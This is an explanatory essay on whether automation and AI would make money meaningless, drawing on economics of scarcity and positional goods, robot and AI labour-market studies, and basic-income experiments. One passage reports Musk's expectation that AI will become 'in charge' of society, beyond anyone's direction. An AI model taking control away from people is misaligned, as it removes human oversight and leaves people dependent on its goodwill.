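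Korinek argues that growth shifts scarcity to whatever people cannot make more of. He calls robots and chips reproducible because factories can make more of them. The Nvidia Blackwell GB200, an AI chip, cost around $60,000 when he was writing in 2024, and he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Land is irreproducible, and energy and raw materials are in limited supply. Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, makes the same point about land in central Stockholm in LUSEM's *Musk, Marx and a future without money*. He takes the idea of a moneyless economy seriously but doubts the ten-year timetable.

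Musk's own account of the AI industry fits Korinek's. He told Beddoes that, outside China, factories are making AI chips faster than utilities can supply the electricity to run them. According to Lichtenberg, he has also described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which robots would make unnecessary. But prices also determine who gets copper, electricity and building plots, and robot makers would compete for all three.

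Land may be less scarce than the example implies. Korinek notes that high land prices have led to inventions that save land, such as skyscrapers. Much city land is also expensive because it is near jobs, and if those jobs disappeared, people could move somewhere cheaper. Land near a famous university would probably stay scarce, because more people would want to live there if more people studied.

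### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch thought rich societies would run into this problem even without a shortage of land or energy. His book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) divides the economy into a material part and a positional part. In the material economy, firms can keep raising output per worker without making the product worse. The positional economy contains things that are scarce in some absolute or social sense, or that get worse when more people use them.

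Hirsch coined the term positional good but never defined it neatly, and he used it more widely than people usually do now. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply can hardly grow without a loss of quality. This includes status symbols, but also paintings by the Old Masters, senior jobs and access to the seashore. A person can want to live by the sea for the view alone and still have to outbid others for the house. People would therefore still compete for such goods even if they stopped caring about status.

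According to Tyssedal, Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. It may become crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and newer suburbs then cut them off from it. It may go to the highest bidder, as holiday land does. Or the people who control it may screen applicants more strictly, as when employers ask for a degree for a job that school-leavers used to get. Hirsch thought all three tended to be wasteful, because people spend more money and effort competing for the same number of houses and jobs.

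Hirsch concluded that growth would end in frustration, because as basic needs are met, people want more of the things that growth cannot provide. The abstract of *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter from his book, concludes that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership. If this is right, a moneyless economy is impossible and general satiation is unlikely.

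In *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016), the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that not every American can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard, but he calls Hirsch's conclusion needlessly gloomy. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, gives a more exact reason to doubt that conclusion. As other goods get cheaper, people have to give up more of them to compete for status, and this may discourage competition more than people's greater interest in status encourages it.

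In the household's budget, for example, moving to a less fashionable district and cutting the rent by a quarter would save 10 before the robots, enough to buy a sixth of its manufactured goods. Afterwards, the same move saves 15, enough to buy two and a half times the full original quantity. Staying in the fashionable district now means giving up fifteen times as many goods, and some families will decide it is not worth it. The paper concludes that theory alone gives no reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. That weakens Hirsch's prediction of growing frustration, but some people would still want a fashionable address and have to compete for it.

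The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* argues that wages could disappear as the main way people get goods while prices continued to ration access to exclusive schools and desirable neighbourhoods.

### Would money matter more?

Another argument is that money would matter more than it does now, even if everyone had a comfortable income. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present, because able people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many of the best care more about a project than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money then, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead.

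AI that could match the best engineers would remove these obstacles. Its owner could copy it, so anyone able to pay for the computing could hire a thousand copies. Investors could rent that ability instead of looking for a brilliant founder, and a founder with no money would have nothing else to sell them. Money would buy more, and people without it would lose their main way of getting it. Whoever was rich when the machines arrived would tend to stay rich. According to this argument, political choice would be unlikely to change this, because large falls in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, epidemics and the collapse of states.

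The argument is about influence and ambition more than hardship. It matters for study because a degree has been one of the main ways for people without money to earn it. If talent no longer earned money, a poor student could still learn as much as a rich one but could not use that learning to catch up financially.

One reply is that some kinds of capital would earn much more than others. In the bicycle town, once there were more robots than the work required, competition between their owners pushed rents towards zero. If factories can keep making AI systems and robots but electricity and land run short, the gains will go mainly to the owners of power stations and land. People who own nothing would still be in the same position.

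A better reply is that societies can change who owns capital. Beddoes asked Musk about giving the public shares, and mentioned Alaska's wealth fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. Musk answered that anybody could now buy shares in SpaceX. That is little help to people without savings, but a fund could hold the shares for them, and the argument is a reason for governments to set one up while workers still have bargaining power. Whether the owners would allow it depends on power and conflict.

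People might also care less about changing the world than the argument requires. Someone with a good income, friends and a choir to sing in may be comfortable and not mind that investors run the rocket industry, but the investors would still be running it.

Musk has a different reply, which has little to do with abundance. He told Beddoes that his wealth mainly gives him control over the direction of his companies for a time. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* puts his share of SpaceX's votes at more than 80 per cent. Musk expects that control to stop mattering once AI is clever enough to be in charge. Money would then lose its power because nobody, however rich, could direct the machines, and everyone's supply of goods would depend on the machines being well disposed to people.

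Until then, control is as scarce as any good Hirsch described, since only one person can have the final say in a company. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this point in July 2026, when he proposed that Musk pledge his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036, as Fortune (2026) reported. If money really will not matter by then, Musk would lose only his voting power by making the pledge.

### Which parts of study are free

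A large part of education already meets the conditions for a free good. A recorded lecture costs almost nothing to copy, and one person can watch it without preventing others from doing so. Millions of older books are out of copyright and free to read online. AI tutoring is close to free, though each answer uses some electricity and computing time, and companies limit how much people can ask without paying.

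When knowledge is not free, the reason is often legal. Copyright stops others from copying a digital textbook, so its publisher can charge £60 for it even though copies cost nothing to make. Korinek calls this artificial scarcity. A new copyright law could change the textbook's price, but more robots would not. Copyright gives authors an incentive to produce, as similar protections do for inventors, and Korinek suggests reconsidering how strong such protection should be as AI speeds up the creation of ideas.

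Prices are therefore a poor guide to what is worth learning. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that something digital can be very beneficial and still cost next to nothing once it is plentiful. A free course in statistics may teach as much as one that costs £9,000, but it does not come with the same certificate, classmates or teachers.

Hirsch's son Donald, a social policy consultant, discusses this gap in *Note Biografiche*, an essay written about 25 years after the book. He recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for anyone to use, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. He thinks wider schooling can make a whole economy more productive, though employers keep using qualifications as a filter well beyond the point at which they show whether someone can do the job.

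The parts of study that remain scarce differ in how far machines could help:

- **Selective places.** These are positional goods, so automation cannot provide more of them.
- **Mentors' time.** A supervisor with ten hours a week can give ten students an hour each, or a hundred students six minutes. If many more people studied, more of them could become mentors, so the average student need not lose out. The most sought-after mentors would still have only ten hours.
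- **Laboratories.** Robots could make ordinary benches and instruments cheap. The largest telescopes and particle accelerators are too few to go round, and they depend on particular sites and a lot of energy.
- **Computing.** Chips should keep getting cheaper, but students would compete for them with companies and governments that have other uses for the same electricity.

Someone who wants to learn history for its own sake needs almost nothing from this list except perhaps a mentor. Their main constraint is time, and a moneyless economy would give them little that a secure income would not. Someone who wants a place at a top university would face more rivals if other people had more free time. Abundance would most help people who want to learn subjects that need equipment, such as chemistry, as long as robots could supply the laboratories.

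### Sharing out places without money

A university that did not use prices would still have to decide whom to admit if, for example, it had 1,000 places and 5,000 new applicants a year.

If the course used a queue, the line would grow by 4,000 people a year. After five years, 20,000 people would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another twenty years to get in. The queue would stop growing only when the wait deterred four in five applicants. Those left would be the most patient or the least busy, not necessarily those who would gain the most from the course. Queues work better for things that people need briefly, such as an hour on a microscope.

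With a lottery, each applicant would have a one-in-five chance, and no one could improve the odds by paying or cramming. Some places would go to people who could not follow the course, so a university might set a basic test and draw lots among those who passed. For several decades, Dutch medical schools drew lots among qualified applicants and gave better odds to those with higher marks. A lottery would also reduce the positional value of a place, because winning one would be a matter of luck. Applicants who wanted the prestige would have less reason to apply, which would improve the odds for those who wanted the teaching.

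An examination would match places to ability more closely and so preserve their prestige, but it would also lead to the harder screening that Hirsch described. If 5,000 applicants each prepare for 500 hours, they spend 2.5 million hours competing for 1,000 places. If free time raises the number of applicants to 20,000, they spend 10 million hours competing for the same places. Some of that preparation teaches things worth knowing, but a survey would record all of it as study, including the hours candidates spent on exam technique only to keep up with rivals. Free AI tutoring would narrow the advantage of families who can pay for tutors, but it might leave long hours as the main way to get ahead.

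Panels of experts can also decide who gets a scarce resource, as astronomers do when they judge proposals for time on large telescopes. This works better for research, where the panel can assess a plan, than for admitting eighteen-year-olds to university.

Any of these systems would have to forbid resale, or money would regain its value. Donald Hirsch considered this problem with road space in London. The city could give every resident a voucher for an equal share, but if residents could sell their vouchers, poorer people would probably sell more of them because they had more pressing needs. Similarly, if everyone received a voucher for twenty hours with a mentor of their choice, a tenant short of rent would sell it, and the mentor's hours would have a price again.

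## What automation has done to jobs so far

Goods can become as cheap as Musk predicts only if machines do most of the work. By late 2026, robots did a great deal of work in factories but much less elsewhere, and software had begun to take over office tasks. Industrial robots have been in use long enough for economists to trace what happened to the workers they replaced.

### Robots in late 2026

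Factories were using about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 11 per cent more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59 per cent. The United States came second with almost 38,500, while installations fell in Japan and Germany. The federation forecasts that installations will reach 806,000 a year by 2029.

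An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Most stand in one place and handle parts that arrive in a known position. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) ranked South Korea first for robot density, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and Germany third, with 469. Even South Korean factories therefore have about nine employees per robot. At the installation rate forecast for 2029, factories would take more than 1,200 years to reach the billion robots that Musk expects.

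His forecast therefore depends on humanoid robots, which are supposed to walk into any workplace and use tools made for people. Tesla began early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year is in place. At that rate, it would make more robots in a year than factories worldwide installed in 2025. Musk said reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

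At Davos, Musk gave the end of 2027 as the date for selling humanoids to the public. By October, it had become the date for the first deliveries to other companies, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Musk said Tesla must first fix the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability of a machine that must not wear out after a month. Tesla's financial report did not give the number of robots made, ordered or sold, as 易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build the robots. In September, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that output had risen roughly tenfold in recent months but that Tesla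 was still struggling to build the robots reliably.

The hands are the hardest part to build. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold something delicate and tough enough to survive constant use, and unlike human skin they do not heal. The AI is also hard to train because there is too little data on physical tasks. Tesla's cars send back driving data from millions of journeys, but no comparable fleet of robots is collecting data on tasks such as folding towels or fitting cables. Tesla plans to build between 10,000 and 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Musk said that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripted routines that would not work in the real world, and he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Lambert thought two rivals, XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics, were at least as far along as Tesla, though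 they face the same difficulties.

Machines built for one job have got further than general-purpose robots. Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In many of Amazon's warehouses, wheeled robots bring shelves to workers, who pick out the items, and robotic arms have begun to do some of the picking. None of these machines could clean a hotel bathroom, and general-purpose robots still cannot reliably handle unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place for months on end, which is roughly what a cleaner or a plumber does.

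### Industrial robots and American jobs

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) is the best-known measurement of how robots affect employment. It compared the 722 commuting zones that make up the mainland United States. A commuting zone is an area within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so the paper estimated the number from the industries there.

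Suppose two towns have 10,000 workers each, with 2,000 making cars in the first and 100 in the second. If carmakers across the country install 50 robots for every 1,000 car workers, the first town should get about 100 robots, or 10 per 1,000 workers, and the second about five, or 0.5 per 1,000. If robots destroy jobs, employment should do worse in the first town.

American carmakers may have bought robots because they were already in trouble, and that trouble, rather than the robots, might have cost the jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore based their predictions on how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe, which was ahead of the United States, because a local problem such as a strike in Detroit would not lead French factories to buy robots. A shock that hit one industry everywhere could still distort the results, so they also accounted for Chinese imports and the general decline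 of routine work. They also checked that the zones most exposed to robots had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio (the share of its people who have a job) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with other zones. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so a loss of 3.9 jobs per thousand people comes to roughly six jobs per robot.

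Each robot led to the loss of more jobs than it could do itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that one robot does the work of about three people. The other jobs were lost because people who no longer had a factory wage spent less, so shops, builders and hairdressers in the same area needed fewer staff. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing.

The national effect is smaller than the local one, because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and some of them own shares in the firms that make them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers cut the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 per cent. The United States added about that many robots in the period. Someone on $40,000 a year would earn about $170 less a year. The national figures depend on a model of how the zones trade with each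 other, and they advise more caution with these figures than with the local ones.

When they extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect shrank by about 40 per cent and the wage effect grew by about the same proportion. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas and that this may have brought back some of the jobs, as competitive models of the labour market predict.

These effects are modest compared with fears of mass unemployment. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison, imports from China eliminated about two and a half times as many jobs in American areas over a similar period. But the United States had few robots to begin with. Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper also applies its estimates to two Boston Consulting Group forecasts for 2025. If the world's robot stock grew a little less than threefold in a decade, American employment would be 0.6 percentage points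 lower, and if it quadrupled, one point lower. The stock grew from around 1.5 million to 5 million, between the two forecasts, but so much of the growth was in China that the American loss is probably smaller than either figure. It isn't safe to extrapolate from these estimates to a country where robots do most manual work. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that employment and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread, and in task models wages can rise for a long time before they collapse.

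The model in which robots replace only workers without degrees predicts that graduates gain, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found no gain for any education group. They were surprised that even people with a master's degree or a doctorate did not gain. Graduates did lose less, so in towns with many robots a degree was useful mainly as protection. Among workers without a degree, wages fell for all but the best-paid 15 per cent, while among graduates they clearly fell only for the lowest-paid 15 per cent.

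### Why Germany lost fewer jobs

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. They found that robots had no effect on total employment, although Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. Robots did reduce the number of factory jobs, but other industries in the same counties added about as many.

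| Local jobs for each extra robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2 to 3 lost | 1.7 lost |
| Other industries | about 4 lost | 2.0 gained |
| Total | about 6 lost | 0.3 gained |

American and German factories cut jobs at fairly similar rates. Most of the difference between the countries came from jobs outside factories, which American areas lost and German areas gained.

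Dauth and colleagues' German estimates for each part of the economy are imprecise. By the more cautious of their two margins of error, neither the job losses in manufacturing nor the gains elsewhere clearly differ from zero. Their estimate for total employment is firmer, because it rules out a fall close to the American one, which was about 1 per cent of employment for each extra robot per thousand workers.

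Dauth and colleagues used German social security records, which follow individuals from job to job, to see how robots affected different workers. People already working in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their own plant when robots arrived. Employers moved them to new tasks, in occupations that paid better and involved less routine work. Those who had to leave found it harder to get another manufacturing job and usually took a pay cut from which they did not easily recover. Average earnings hardly changed because these gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Staying with the same employer made a large difference to how a worker fared, while having a degree made little.

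One reason for the contrast with the United States is that German employers find it harder to dismiss people. Many larger firms have works councils, elected bodies of employees that can bargain over how to avoid mass layoffs. In regions where union membership was above the median, the effect of robots in keeping workers at their original plants was twice as large as elsewhere, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs was a third as large. Unions may not explain the whole difference, since the regions could differ in other ways, but the pattern also held among areas within the same federal state.

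Job security also helps explain what happened outside manufacturing. Robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany, so local shops did not lose customers as they did in the United States. Exports also helped, because robots made German cars cheaper to produce and worldwide sales allowed output to grow enough to keep people busy on tasks robots could not do. In Dauth and colleagues' data, the gain in service jobs came entirely from robots in the car industry.

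Almost all the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as computing, cleaning and security. Some of them may be old factory jobs that are now classified as services. When a plant hires a cleaning contractor, for example, its cleaning jobs move from manufacturing to services even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues similarly suggest that automation may be changing which work firms do for themselves.

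Much of this stability came from factories keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer school-leavers, who started work in services instead. Over half of the manufacturing jobs that disappeared were ones that newcomers to the labour market would otherwise have taken. More young people in these areas also went to university rather than into vocational training, the apprenticeship route that had long led into German factories.

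This is the closest match in the employment records to the popular argument, since robots arrived and more people studied, but the reason was different. These young Germans still had to earn a living, and they changed their education because the old route led to fewer good jobs. They also replaced one kind of training with another, so the hours they spent learning may have changed much less than the number of university students. Their choice made sense as long as machines were not doing graduate work as well.

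### AI and office work

By 2025 that competition had started. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the study that drew most attention, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

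Other economists doubted that AI was the cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and at about the same time technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Firms cut back on juniors first in any downturn. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They left out technology firms and compared jobs within the same company, which would remove any shock that hit the whole firm equally, and the gap remained. But a hiring freeze could still fall harder on programmers than on warehouse staff at the same firm for reasons unrelated to AI.

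*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in eleven occupations exposed to chatbots and linked their answers to official pay records. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. Most of these workers already had jobs, so the study is a weaker test of whether employers had stopped hiring beginners. It also relies on surveys from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could do much less than the systems of late 2026.

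The American evidence for 2026 is also inconclusive. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found lower wages in jobs exposed to AI and no detectable difference in employment, while the payroll study found fewer jobs for young workers and little change in pay. Both employment findings could be right, because a loss confined to people under 26 is easy to miss in an average over all ages. A cautious reading is that AI has made it harder to start some office careers but has not yet pushed many people out of them.

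Call centres offer a simpler case, because the job is mostly answering questions, which chatbots can do. Employment in them had grown for more than a decade, but *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts it 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Headcount fell in only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

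The timing fits AI, and Revelio's figures are partial evidence against another possible explanation, a general slump in office work. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT launched, the other jobs kept growing while call-centre employment stalled or shrank, so something specific to call centres must have changed. TP, one of the largest operators, says it aims to save between €150 million and €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

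The Philippines, which answers a large share of the English-speaking world's calls, seems to contradict this. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes back-office and computing work, so it could rise even if call centres shrank. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, offered another explanation in Fortune (2026). AI that translates or smooths conversation makes it easier to hire people in other countries, much as automatic translation of eBay listings once raised exports by 17.5 per cent. Revelio's figures are partly consistent with that, since the decline began in rich countries. A firm in Ohio might use AI to handle half its calls and send the other half to Manila, leaving fewer call-centre workers in the world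 but more in the Philippines.

### Lower pay instead of free time

Revelio also followed people who left call centres in middle-income countries for other work. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher and the number of jobs is growing. These shares leave out anyone who left and found no other work.

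Lower pay makes fees harder to afford and can lead people to work longer hours, as with the warehouse worker whose wage fell to £5. Someone who moves from a call centre to a shop loses income without gaining free time. German factory workers who had to leave their plants were in much the same position. Those who stayed learned new tasks, but they did so at work because their employers needed those tasks done.

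The Americans who found no other job gained free time but lost the wage that would have paid for a course. This is the unemployment Russell described in his story of the pin-makers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate puts it at 400,000 jobs. The group was small, and most of the others who lost a job to a machine took another one. In this record, the popular argument fails at its third step, before the fourth and fifth apply.

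German school-leavers in the 1990s and 2000s could avoid competing with robots for work by going to university. Machines are now taking over mental work at least as fast as manual work, so it is much less clear how school-leavers today could avoid competing with them.

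## Studies of people who received an income without having to work

Some Americans lost their jobs to robots without gaining another income. Several experiments have instead given people an income and let them keep their jobs. The results bear on the argument's claims that people with a secure income would have free time and would spend it studying.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

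The largest trial of this kind in the United States ran from November 2020 to October 2023. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, designed it with university economists. Two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. All were between 21 and 40, with household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. A random draw decided who got the larger sum, so the two groups were alike at the start and later differences should be due to the money. The average household had an income of about $29,900 a year before the trial, and the payments raised it by 40 per cent.

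Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026) that people who received a guaranteed income worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned about $1,800 a year less.

Most of the 1.3-hour average drop in weekly work came from people who had no job at all. The average would fall by the same amount if four recipients in every hundred gave up a 32-hour week and the rest changed nothing. A few people therefore gained enough time for a full course of study, while most gained almost none.

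Recipients kept diaries of whole days on a phone app, and most of the extra time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even a small increase in time spent on self-improvement. They also checked enrolment records covering 97 per cent of American colleges and found no significant effect on post-secondary study. They had asked researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research to forecast the results. The researchers were nearly right about working hours, but they expected college enrolment to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, whereas the estimate for the final year was zero.

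The payments were not really large enough to live on as a student. Recipients had personal incomes of about $21,000 before the trial, so with the payments someone who kept working had about $33,000 a year, while someone who gave up work to study had $12,000 and had to pay tuition. The payments lasted three years, and an American bachelor's degree normally takes four. More than half of the recipients also had children at home.

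Some recipients used the money to learn. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a woman it calls Tara, who left her job after a car accident and spent a year on a training scheme and internship that paid between $300 and $600 a month. She could not have lived on that without the payments, and she finished with a full-time job at a multinational company. Another recipient, Shawn, had been working 72 hours a week. He took a break, mostly played video games, and was happy with that choice.

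### The rise among people under 30

The result for people in their twenties looks more hopeful. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* highlights the 2024 figures for this group. It was published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours generous benefits. Recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent 1.08 hours more in higher education. The extra study equals over half the reduction in work, but the averages cannot establish whether the people who cut their hours were the same people who studied more.

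Vivalt and colleagues tested a very large number of effects, which makes false positives likely. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. If researchers test twenty unrelated outcomes that the money did not affect, the probability that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Vivalt and colleagues therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, the rise in study among younger recipients is not significant, and in the 2026 revision most of the estimates for this group are not significant even before it.

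Recipients over 30 also spent 0.6 fewer hours a week in higher education than their peers. This could be chance, since splitting a sample by age will often show one group slightly above zero and the other slightly below, even when a payment has no effect on anyone. The think tank suggested that older people go back to college mainly when they have lost a job and need a fallback, which the payments made less necessary. That may be right, but nobody predicted it. Since about 54 per cent of participants were under 30, the effects on the two age groups average only about 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, a week.

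The rise is still worth taking seriously. Vivalt and colleagues decided to compare age groups before they saw the results, because younger people have longer to benefit from a qualification. An older set of experiments also found that teenagers moved from work to school. But only about 540 recipients were in their twenties, and the trial was too small for firm conclusions about particular groups, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional income Study (ORUS)* (2024).

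### The German pilot

The German trial was a better test of whether adults would study if they could afford to. From June 2021, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid participants €1,200 a month for three years. About 140,000 private donors covered the cost, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. German public universities charge almost no tuition, and €1,200 was more than the maximum state grant for students. The standard length of a German bachelor's degree is three years, so the payments could have supported a recipient through a whole degree.

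*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received monthly payments with 1,580 similar people who did not. All of them were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month when they applied. Employment did not change. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, the same as in the American trial, but there were so few of them that the margin of error includes zero.

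The share of recipients in training or education was 2.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the money, which is about three people out of 107. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 8. The share fell in both groups over the three years as people finished their courses, but it fell less among recipients (2.9 points) than in the comparison group (5.5 points). Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the money may have let some people stay on courses they had already started.

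The organisers gave the public a more confident account in Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *People work better when they're not driven by fear*, writing that enrolment in academic studies had "increased significantly". This does not directly contradict the paper, because academic study is a narrower category than training or education, but with 107 recipients the increase can only be a handful of people. The organisers also reported that recipients had more than five extra hours a week for sleep, exercise and seeing people, though they did only one hour less paid work.

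### Teenagers in the negative income tax experiments

The American government ran four earlier experiments between 1968 and 1982 to test a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as a family earns more. Suppose a family is guaranteed $4,000 a year and loses 50 cents of that for each dollar it earns. If it earns $3,000, its payment is $2,500, and at $8,000 the payment stops. The guarantees in the experiments ranged from half the poverty line to well above it, and most families received payments for three to five years. In each experiment, researchers compared these families with similar ones outside the scheme.

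| Place | Years | Families, including the comparison group | Effect on schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | About 1,360 | Teenagers were more likely to finish high school |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–72 | About 810 | Younger children's attendance and marks improved in North Carolina but not in Iowa |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | About 1,800 | Reading scores rose in grades 4 to 6 but not among older children |
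| Seattle and Denver | 1970–82 | About 4,800 | More people aged 16 to 21 were in school |

In 1985 the economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments and found that, on average, husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three weeks, and young people by about four. The young people's time went largely into school. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cites a 1984 paper by Steven Venti, who found that income support reduced the share of people aged 16 to 21 who worked by 12.6 percentage points and raised the share enrolled in school by 8.8 points.

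Unlike a basic income, a negative income tax pays a family less as it earns more. In the example, an extra dollar of earnings leaves the family only 50 cents better off. Where a teenager's wages counted as family income, the scheme therefore halved the reward for working as well as supporting the household. Teenagers gave up less income by staying in school, much as they would if robots pushed down the wages of unskilled workers, so the experiments are closer to the situation in the popular argument than a plain cash payment is.

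The experiments had serious flaws. According to Vivalt and colleagues, researchers made mistakes in assigning families to groups, families dropped out at different rates in different groups, and many misreported their income. Families on the scheme had a reason to hide earnings, which would have reduced their payments, but no such reason to invent school enrolments. The fall in work was therefore probably smaller than it looked.

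The Seattle and Denver experiments also offered some adults advice and paid half or all of the cost of their courses. These adults studied more, but most did not earn more afterwards. Paying for courses seems to have been a better way to get adults to study than giving them cash.

### A whole town in Manitoba

In most experiments, recipients are scattered among people who get nothing. But in the 1970s, the Canadian province of Manitoba ran a scheme called Mincome that covered the whole town of Dauphin, which had about 10,000 people, as well as a sample of families in Winnipeg. From 1975, any household in Dauphin could claim for about three years. A family with no other income received 60 per cent of the official low-income line, and the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar the family earned.

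In Winnipeg, where researchers could compare recipients with a control group, men cut their hours by about 1 per cent, married women by 3 per cent and unmarried women by 5 per cent. The effect seems to have been larger in Dauphin, where the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner later estimated that the share of people working or looking for work fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attributed nearly 30 per cent of that fall to the whole community taking part, since it is easier to turn down a job when neighbours are doing the same and nobody thinks it odd.

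Staying in school may have spread in the same way. In *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), the economist Evelyn Forget used provincial records to calculate the share of Grade 11 pupils who went on to Grade 12, the last year of high school. During the experiment, this share rose in Dauphin compared with Winnipeg and the rest of rural Manitoba, then fell back. Only about a third of Dauphin's families received money, which seems too few to account for the whole change. Forget suggested a social multiplier, in which some teenagers stayed in school because their families could now manage without their wages, and others stayed because their friends had.

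The Dauphin payments provide the best evidence that study can become more popular when many people are freed from work at once, but this evidence comes from one town over a few years. Dauphin was not chosen at random from a large number of towns, so a local change unrelated to the payments could have kept pupils in school.

### The Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and has shared part of the profits among its members ever since. In the early years, each adult received about $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked. Unlike the payments in the experiments, these had no end date.

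By chance, researchers had begun studying children's mental health in the same area in 1993, three years before the payments started. They followed 1,420 children, about a quarter of them American Indian, who were 9, 11 or 13 at the start. The youngest group lived with the payments for about six years before turning 18, and the oldest for about two. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2010) compared the gap between younger and older Cherokee children with the same gap among their non-Indian neighbours, who received no payments. This comparison removes differences between the two communities and changes that affected every child in the area.

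In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21. Their parents did not work less. Akee and colleagues thought better parenting was the most likely explanation, since parents under less strain got on better with their children and supervised them more closely.

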